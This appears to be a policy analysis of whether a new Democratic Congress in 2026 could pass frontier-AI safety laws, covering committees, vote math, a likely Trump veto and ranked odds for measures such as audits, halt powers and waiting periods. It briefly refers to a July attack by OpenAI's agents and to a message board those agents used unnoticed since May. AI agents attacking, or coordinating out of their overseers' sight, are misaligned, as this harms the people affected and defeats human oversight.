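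*The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) criticizes Schumer for holding nine private "AI Insight Forums" when he last led the Senate. Technology executives got unusual access to senators, and the resulting report mostly recommended new funding. Bills on deceptive election content, high-risk AI systems and privacy all failed. Hickok and Rotenberg think the secrecy contributed, because neither the press nor the public understood the proposals well enough to demand action.

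Schumer blamed Republicans for walking away from negotiations. His explanation seems at least as good, since Democrats then held 51 Senate seats, needed nine Republican votes to end a filibuster, and faced a Republican House. They now need four Republican votes and will control both chambers.

Van Hollen's defeat probably hurts the more ambitious proposals a little. His supporters included Sanders, Slotkin and several new senators, but they had reasons besides AI. *The Senators Who Voted for Van Hollen Over Schumer* (Lee, 2026) reports that Peter Welch of Vermont, who voted for him, stressed affordability and resisting the Trump administration, so the twelve votes for Van Hollen don't show that twelve senators would insist on a waiting period.

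### Who would write the bill

Bills ordinarily go through the standing committees. The FRONTIER Act went to House Energy and Commerce and the AI Kill Switch Act to House Homeland Security. A companion bill in the Senate would naturally go to Senate Commerce. Democrats usually give the chair to a committee's senior member from the previous Congress, so the likely chairs are Maria Cantwell of Washington at Senate Commerce and Frank Pallone of New Jersey at House Energy and Commerce. Zoe Lofgren of California is seeking the chair of House Science and, according to Claims Journal, wants "responsible regulations for AI while also fostering innovation".

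Several Democrats think the standing committees are too slow or too divided for this. Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico called for a bipartisan Senate select committee in September (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). Hickenlooper took up the idea in a letter to the two candidates for leader on 19 November, suggesting a committee with "the power and resources" to keep up with AI, which could complement the existing ones (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). In the House, Lieu has privately pitched Democratic leaders on a select committee, according to Solender.

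Van Hollen and Slotkin prefer a joint committee of both chambers. Slotkin's model is the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which Congress created in 1946 to oversee nuclear technology. That committee could send bills directly to the floor of each chamber, whereas most joint committees since then have only been able to study a subject and hold hearings.

To speed up legislation, a new AI committee would need the same power. Without it, the committee could only make recommendations, which the standing committees could ignore. But giving it that power would take work away from some of the most senior members of Congress, who would have good reason to resist. The committee would also need members, rules and expert staff before it could start, and this Congress lasts only 24 months.

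The quickest approach is probably to let the standing committees finish a bill on testing and incident reports, since they already have bill text. A select or joint committee could meanwhile work on the waiting period and industry-wide pacing, where Congress still lacks basic definitions. Democrats shouldn't delay the first bill while they argue about how to structure the second.

### The votes

The final Senate count is 56 to 44, and the likely House count is 260 to 175. If every member votes and every Democrat supports the bill, the numbers are:

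| Vote | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed | Share of all Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House passage | 218 | 260 | 0 | 0% |
| Senate cloture | 60 | 56 | 4 | 9% |
| Senate passage | 51 | 56 | 0 | 0% |
| House override | 290 | 260 | 30 | 17% |
| Senate override | 67 | 56 | 11 | 25% |

House Democrats can lose 42 of their own votes and still pass a bill without Republicans. In the Senate, a bill's supporters must replace each Democrat who defects on cloture with a Republican. If Democrats unexpectedly won both Louisiana runoffs, they would need 28 Republicans to override a veto in the House.

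A Republican who didn't want to defy Trump openly could still help override a veto by not voting, because an override takes two thirds of those voting. If ten House Republicans skipped the vote, the threshold would fall from 290 to 284, and Democrats would need 24 Republicans instead of 30. Cloture in the Senate takes 60 votes even if some senators are absent, because the rule counts all sitting senators.

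Democrats may not vote together. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described a party split in June between members who wanted a compromise with Republicans and members who wanted sweeping rules. Trump carried eight of the nine states where Democrats gained a Senate seat in the election, according to Inquisitr's *Mary Peltola beats Dan Sullivan as Democrats clinch 56-44 Senate majority* (2026). The new senators from those states may like the idea of restraining technology companies but could be wary of a bill that opponents describe as slowing American industry.

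Some people speculate that John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, might change parties. Outside the Beltway's *Democrats Win 56 Senate Seats* (2026) predicts that he will stay, partly because being in the majority is more enjoyable. If he left and voted with the Republicans, Democrats would need five Republicans for cloture and twelve to override a veto.

Senate Democrats could abolish the 60-vote requirement with a simple majority. They would then no longer need four Republican votes, but Trump could still veto their bills. A bill he would sign could probably attract four Republican senators anyway, so abolishing the requirement would mostly let Democrats send him bills he would reject.

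### Would Trump veto it?

Many of Trump's statements suggest that he would veto such a law. On 14 September he wrote on Truth Social that the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity "is a HOAX", in a post that Solender links to. He wrote that strong regulation would drive AI companies into "oblivion and bankruptcy", and that nobody would stop AI during his term. On 6 November, after his party lost Congress, he said he would work with states that "want to become RICH" by embracing AI.

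But about two weeks after the "hoax" post, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six AI companies. The executives at the meeting included Amodei, Brockman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai and Nvidia's Jensen Huang, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). "Super Intelligence" is Trump's new official name for AI in general, so the title doesn't mean the Accord covers only AI far beyond human ability.

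The companies that signed the Accord agreed to internal controls, board oversight and audits, including independent ones (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The Accord creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*), so a company that skipped an audit would not be breaking the law, only its promise to the president.

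The Accord matters for legislation because Trump has already endorsed outside checks on frontier models. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding. If it does, Congress could pass a law that Trump could present as his own idea. That law would probably cover audits and risk controls. Nothing in the reports on the Accord suggests it includes a waiting period or a limit on the pace of AI progress.

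The administration's other actions are mixed evidence. In June it disclaimed any licensing requirement, but it also took two of Anthropic's models off the market that month. It seems less opposed to government power over AI than to rules limiting how it uses that power.

Trump also changes his tone quickly. In late November he wrote that he would find it "very hard" to work with Schumer as leader. After the vote on 1 December, he told reporters that Schumer "deserves it", ABC News reports. Neither these remarks nor a single post about hoaxes is strong evidence of what he would do with a bill.

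The president can also let a bill become law without his signature by doing nothing for ten days, not counting Sundays, as long as Congress hasn't adjourned. This would suit a president who didn't want to endorse AI regulation or be blamed for blocking it.

Trump would probably veto a bill that contains all five principles and gives him nothing in return. He could plausibly either sign or veto a bill built on the Accord that includes some preemption.

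### How much Republican support is there?

Republicans have helped write most of the serious proposals. In the House, the FRONTIER Act has three Republican sponsors, Moran co-wrote the Kill Switch bill, and Maloy joined the SAFE AI outline. Russell Fry of South Carolina helped found an Innovators Caucus for small AI businesses, which also wants to start work on a federal framework. That makes at most six House Republicans, some of whom may not be in the next Congress, and overriding a veto would take about 30.

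The prospects for cloture in the Senate look better. Hawley wants mandatory testing, and in September Thune and Cruz were negotiating a power to block unsafe releases. If all three supported a bill, Democrats would need only one more Republican. But senators don't always vote for bills they negotiate, and Thune and Cruz were negotiating when Republicans held the majority.

Two Democrats, George Whitesides and Don Beyer, and one Republican, Moran, founded the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which Newsweek describes as the first congressional caucus focused on the safety and security risks of advanced AI. The caucus can't amend a bill or send one to the floor, but it can introduce Republicans to the subject before anyone asks for their votes. Whitesides rejects the choice between "doing nothing and banning AI altogether", a position more consistent with testing requirements than with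 a pause.

The election changed the incentives of the remaining Republicans. Many of those who lost represented competitive districts, where working with Democrats can be an advantage. Those who remain tend to hold safer seats and have more to fear from a primary challenger backed by Trump. But Trump can't run again, and Republicans who want to win in 2028 have just seen how his unpopularity can hurt their party.

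**Polls.** Support for doing something about AI is broad, but most poll questions reveal little about support for Amodei's measures:

- Pew found that 52% of Americans in June 2026 were more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. Only 9% were more excited than concerned. The question doesn't mention laws.
- NBC's exit poll found that 56% of voters considered "AI and data centers" a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Because the wording combines the two, someone angry about an electricity bill counts the same as someone worried about losing control of AI.
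- A Reuters poll in October found that most voters thought the administration and Congress weren't taking AI's risks seriously enough and wanted new regulations. It is the closest of the three to the question before Congress, but "regulations" could mean almost anything.

Hickok and Rotenberg, who report the Pew and NBC figures, add that 76% of voters opposed a new data center in their community and that voters favored restrictions on data centers in 46 of 47 local ballot measures. Data centers may be the AI issue that most affects how people vote. If so, Democrats could ease much of the public's anger with a law on electricity costs and never address the harder questions about frontier models.

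The Quinnipiac poll in which 91% wanted safety guardrails has the same weakness as the Reuters one, which is that few people will tell a pollster they oppose safety. A more useful question would be whether the government should be able to stop a company from training a model, even if that gave China time to catch up. In the same poll, 74% said they didn't trust the leaders of AI companies. That distrust helps the case for regulation but probably makes Amodei a less effective advocate for it.

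The six companies in the Accord have accepted outside audits in principle, so they will find it hard to argue that a legal requirement is outrageous. Their lobbyists will probably concentrate on who picks the auditor, how large the fines are, and whether the federal law overrides state laws. Companies could more easily oppose a compulsory waiting period, because only Anthropic seems to have asked for one, and OpenAI's proposal for shared limits leaves government out.

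Money from the AI industry and its investors went to both sides of the debate over AI regulation in the 2026 campaign. Leading the Future, a political group whose main donors included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Brockman, raised about $125 million in 2025 to support candidates who favor light national rules. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which backs candidates who want stronger safeguards. Both figures predate most of the campaign.

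Anthropic's donation deserves the same suspicion as its rivals' donations, because a company that pays to help elect members of Congress has an interest in how they oversee its regulators. The industry's money did not produce a friendly Congress, but it may matter more in the 2028 Republican primaries, where donors could fund a challenger to punish one of the few Republicans willing to override a veto.

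### Four ways to make a law

#### A bargain that Trump signs

A bipartisan deal is the most promising route, because it needs the support of only four Republican senators and the president. Democrats could offer to write the Accord into law and override a few overlapping state rules. In return, they would get mandatory audits, incident reports with deadlines, and penalties. Trump would get a national standard and could claim he had made AI safe without stopping it.

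Senate Democrats have other leverage with Trump, who needs their votes to confirm officials and judges and needs both chambers to pass a budget. But Schumer may prefer to use it to negotiate over health care or electricity prices, and some Democrats won't want to give Trump a popular achievement. The negotiations would be easier in 2027 than in 2028, when both parties will be choosing presidential candidates.

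#### An override

An override is very unlikely for an ordinary AI bill. Congress overrode one of Trump's ten vetoes in his first term. In January 2026, the House failed to override his veto of a bill to help finish a water pipeline in Colorado, even though the bill had passed both chambers without recorded opposition. Republicans who vote for a bill may stop supporting it once Trump vetoes it, so a bill would need well over 30 House Republicans at first to be safe.

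#### A must-pass bill

Democrats could also try to put AI rules into a routine bill that Congress has to pass every year, according to Ed Mills, who manages policy research at the financial firm Raymond James and is quoted in Claims Journal. The new Congress should get two chances with the annual defense bill, in late 2027 and late 2028. If the defense bill passed with AI rules in it, Trump would have to accept them or veto the whole bill.

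Congress has already enacted an AI law over Trump's veto, although the AI part wasn't what he objected to. The defense bill for 2021 contained the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which coordinates federal AI research. Trump vetoed the bill partly because it didn't repeal a law that protects internet companies from lawsuits. The House voted 322 to 87 to override him and the Senate 81 to 13, the only override of his first term.

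Attaching a measure to the defense bill protects it from a president who mildly dislikes it, but a determined minority in Congress can still block it. Members negotiate such bills across party lines and usually drop an addition that threatens the whole package. The defense bill also needs 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate. In late 2025, Republicans tried to attach preemption of state AI laws to it and failed.

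It would work best for rules with an obvious link to defense. Congress could require any company that sells frontier models to the military to host embedded evaluators or protect its model weights from foreign spies. Such a rule wouldn't bind developers without military contracts, but it would cover some of the most important companies, and the evaluators there would see practices that affect civilian models too.

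The annual spending bills are a second possibility. They can pay for government testing or deny an agency money for a particular purpose, but such restrictions normally last only a year. The bills could also revive the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science until Congress stopped funding it in 1995. Van Hollen wants to bring the office back, which would mainly take money because Congress never repealed the law that created it.

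#### After a serious incident

Ed Mills thinks a crisis could build enough support to overcome Trump's opposition. Solender says more generally that cooperation between the parties in Congress tends to revive in crises, citing laws on infrastructure, semiconductors and guns that passed after the pandemic and the January 6 attack.

Those examples are only moderately encouraging, because President Biden wanted to sign all three. The July attack by OpenAI's agents is a closer comparison, and it didn't produce a law. By mid-September, House Speaker Mike Johnson had signaled that the House wouldn't act on AI before a six-week recess that lasted until after the election. He warned Congress not to "smother American innovation". Johnson won't control the House in January, but the episode suggests an incident has to hurt people or cost a lot of money before it changes many votes.

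A worse incident would also affect which measures passed. If AI agents shut down hospitals, Congress would probably create a power to switch models off, since that would be the most direct response. It might not adopt a waiting period unless investigators blamed a model's role in building its successor. Emergency laws tend to use existing text, so lawmakers have a good reason to fix the definitions in the Kill Switch bill before an emergency.

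### What a majority can do without a new law

Democrats will control every committee in January, so they can hold hearings and issue subpoenas without Trump's agreement. Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, wants AI executives to testify under oath. In October, Lofgren and other senior House Democrats asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and SpaceX to describe their security practices and report cases in which their AI tools did things nobody intended. The companies could ignore that letter, but from January a committee could follow it with a subpoena.

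A committee's most useful questions are those that companies' voluntary disclosures leave unanswered. It could ask Anthropic for a breakdown of the 18,000 security issues by severity, or ask OpenAI why nobody shut down the message board its agents had used since May. It could also demand the passages a company cut from an evaluator's report. The committee would have to do some of this in private.

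Congress could also ask the Commerce Department for the testing framework that the department has refused to publish. Administration officials may resist longer than companies. When someone defies a subpoena, Congress usually refers the case for prosecution to the Justice Department, which answers to Trump. A committee can sue instead, but the lawsuit could outlast the Congress.

Hearings cannot delay a training run, but they could make a law more likely by establishing facts that both parties accept. A false statement to Congress is a crime, so executives have a reason to be more careful in testimony than in a blog post. Hickok and Rotenberg are right that the hearings should mostly be public. The private forums of 2023 informed senators but created no record that anyone else could use.

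### What forecasters expect

Most published forecasts are pessimistic, but none includes a numerical estimate. The Reuters story in Claims Journal says any legislation faces "steep odds" while Trump is president. McQue (2026), in *Regulating AI will being a top priority for congressional Democrats*, expects "stiff opposition" from the administration. Londono stresses the veto, but he wants light rules, so he has a reason to emphasize it.

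Ed Mills disagrees, saying the probability of legislation is "much higher than people anticipate". He doesn't say what people anticipate, so he could mean 20% instead of 5%, or 60% instead of 30%. The technology governance expert Nuala O'Connor told Newsweek that companies should expect some congressional action on safety. She sees support in both parties for safety requirements, possibly including independent testing and incident reports, but is unsure whether any legal mechanism could slow the whole industry.

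These forecasts are about different laws, so they conflict less than they seem to. The pessimists are probably right about a bill that slows AI development, and Ed Mills could easily be right about a bill that requires testing.

### The five principles, ranked

The odds below are for a binding federal law by 3 January 2029, when this Congress ends. They are rough judgments, and someone with the same evidence could reasonably double or halve the small ones. The second principle combines testing with halt authority, so the table lists them separately.

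| Rank | Principle | Rough odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Risk assessments and incident disclosure | 40% |
| 2 | Outside testing and auditing | 30% |
| | — some emergency power to halt a model | 15% |
| | — a general power covering training and internal use | 4% |
| 3 | Embedded evaluators at every frontier company | 12% |
| 4 | A compulsory waiting period | 5% |
| 5 | Pacing the whole industry | 2% |

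Risk assessments come first because companies already write them, several states already require some form of them, and the Accord also supports them. A law that left out internal deployment or the start of training could still be a partial success for Amodei.

**Outside testing** has support from Hawley, Trahan and Van Hollen, and from the center of opinion that O'Connor imagines. It ranks lower because someone has to license the testers, pay them and decide what happens when a model fails, and companies can fight each of those decisions.

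Embedded evaluators are less controversial than a waiting period, and Anthropic and OpenAI already have some. But a legislator can get most of the political credit by requiring audits, without requiring a permanent outside team with employee-like access. The most likely version of an evaluator requirement is a condition on military contracts, which would fall short of Amodei's principle.

#### Halt authority

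A narrow halt power has better prospects than its critics might expect. Republicans have co-sponsored one version and negotiated another, and the administration has shown that it values being able to take a model off the market. A law could give officials clearer authority and, in exchange, give companies published criteria and a quick appeal. Companies affected by the events of June might prefer that to the current uncertainty.

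Democrats who vote for the law would be giving the power to stop models to Trump's officials, who would hold it until January 2029. A senator who believes some models should be stopped still has a good reason to vote no if they think the administration would use the power against companies it dislikes. Congress could delay the power until the next president takes office, but then nobody could use it during the two years that worry Amodei most. Abdul El-Sayed, a new Democratic senator from Michigan, campaigned for an independent agency to regulate AI. That would address the worry about Trump, but he would have to sign a bill giving up control over the agency.

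The most likely compromise is a power limited to emergencies, with an early expiry date and fast court review. Officials could use it to withdraw a model that was already causing serious harm, and perhaps to block a release. This would be close to what the SAFE AI outline promises.

Congress is much less likely to grant power over training and internal use. Neither the Senate draft nor the Kill Switch bill clearly provides it, and it would let the government interrupt a company's research, which is harder to defend to Republicans than withdrawing a product that has hurt someone. This could change quickly if an incident that began with an unreleased model caused real damage, because a power limited to released models would then look inadequate.

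#### The waiting period

The waiting period has some political advantages. It doesn't take a product away from anyone, and it requires less judgment from officials than a halt does. It would also be a mild restriction as long as each new model is only slightly better than the last. Congress could start with Anthropic's 14 days and let an agency extend the wait.

At least two Democratic senators have come close to this idea. Hickenlooper has asked colleagues to consider a ban, but has also suggested that AI may not need "unlimited" self-improvement (Gioino 2026, *Newly reelected Sen. John Hickenlooper sketches Democrats' AI line*). He compares frontier models to nuclear weapons and airplanes, which the government regulates without banning every use. A limit on RSI fits that comparison better than a ban does. Van Hollen's plan would need a workable rule for telling acceptable RSI from dangerous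 RSI, and a waiting period could supply one.

A waiting period faces large obstacles in Congress. None of the main bills contains one. Opponents can easily describe it as the government forbidding American companies to use their own best technology while China uses everything it has, and it takes longer to explain why a short wait might be worth it. The measure is also associated with Anthropic, which won't help with Republicans who suspect regulatory capture or Democrats who distrust the industry.

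A rough estimate of the chance that a waiting period becomes law is 5%. This comes from multiplying three guesses: a 30% chance that Democratic leaders put a waiting period in a bill they seriously try to pass, a 40% chance that it then survives negotiations and gets 60 votes in the Senate, and a 40% chance that Trump then lets it become law or Congress overrides him. The last two may be too high. But even if all three were 50%, the overall chance would be only 12.5%.

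A weaker version has a better chance of passing. Congress could require companies to tell the government when a significantly more capable model starts doing AI research, and how much work it does. This wouldn't slow anyone down, but it would give a later Congress the records it needs to set a waiting period, and would show whether companies can separate AI research from other uses of a model. It could also fit into a bill on incident reporting without attracting much attention.

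#### Industry-wide pacing

The fifth principle comes last because it has all the problems of the waiting period and is further from being a bill. Amodei's preferred method would need capability thresholds, safety and security standards at each one, and an agency able to say no to the country's most valuable companies. A cap on computing power would be easier to write, but it would openly limit progress. Trump has promised that nobody will stop AI during his term, and he would probably see little difference between stopping it and slowing it.
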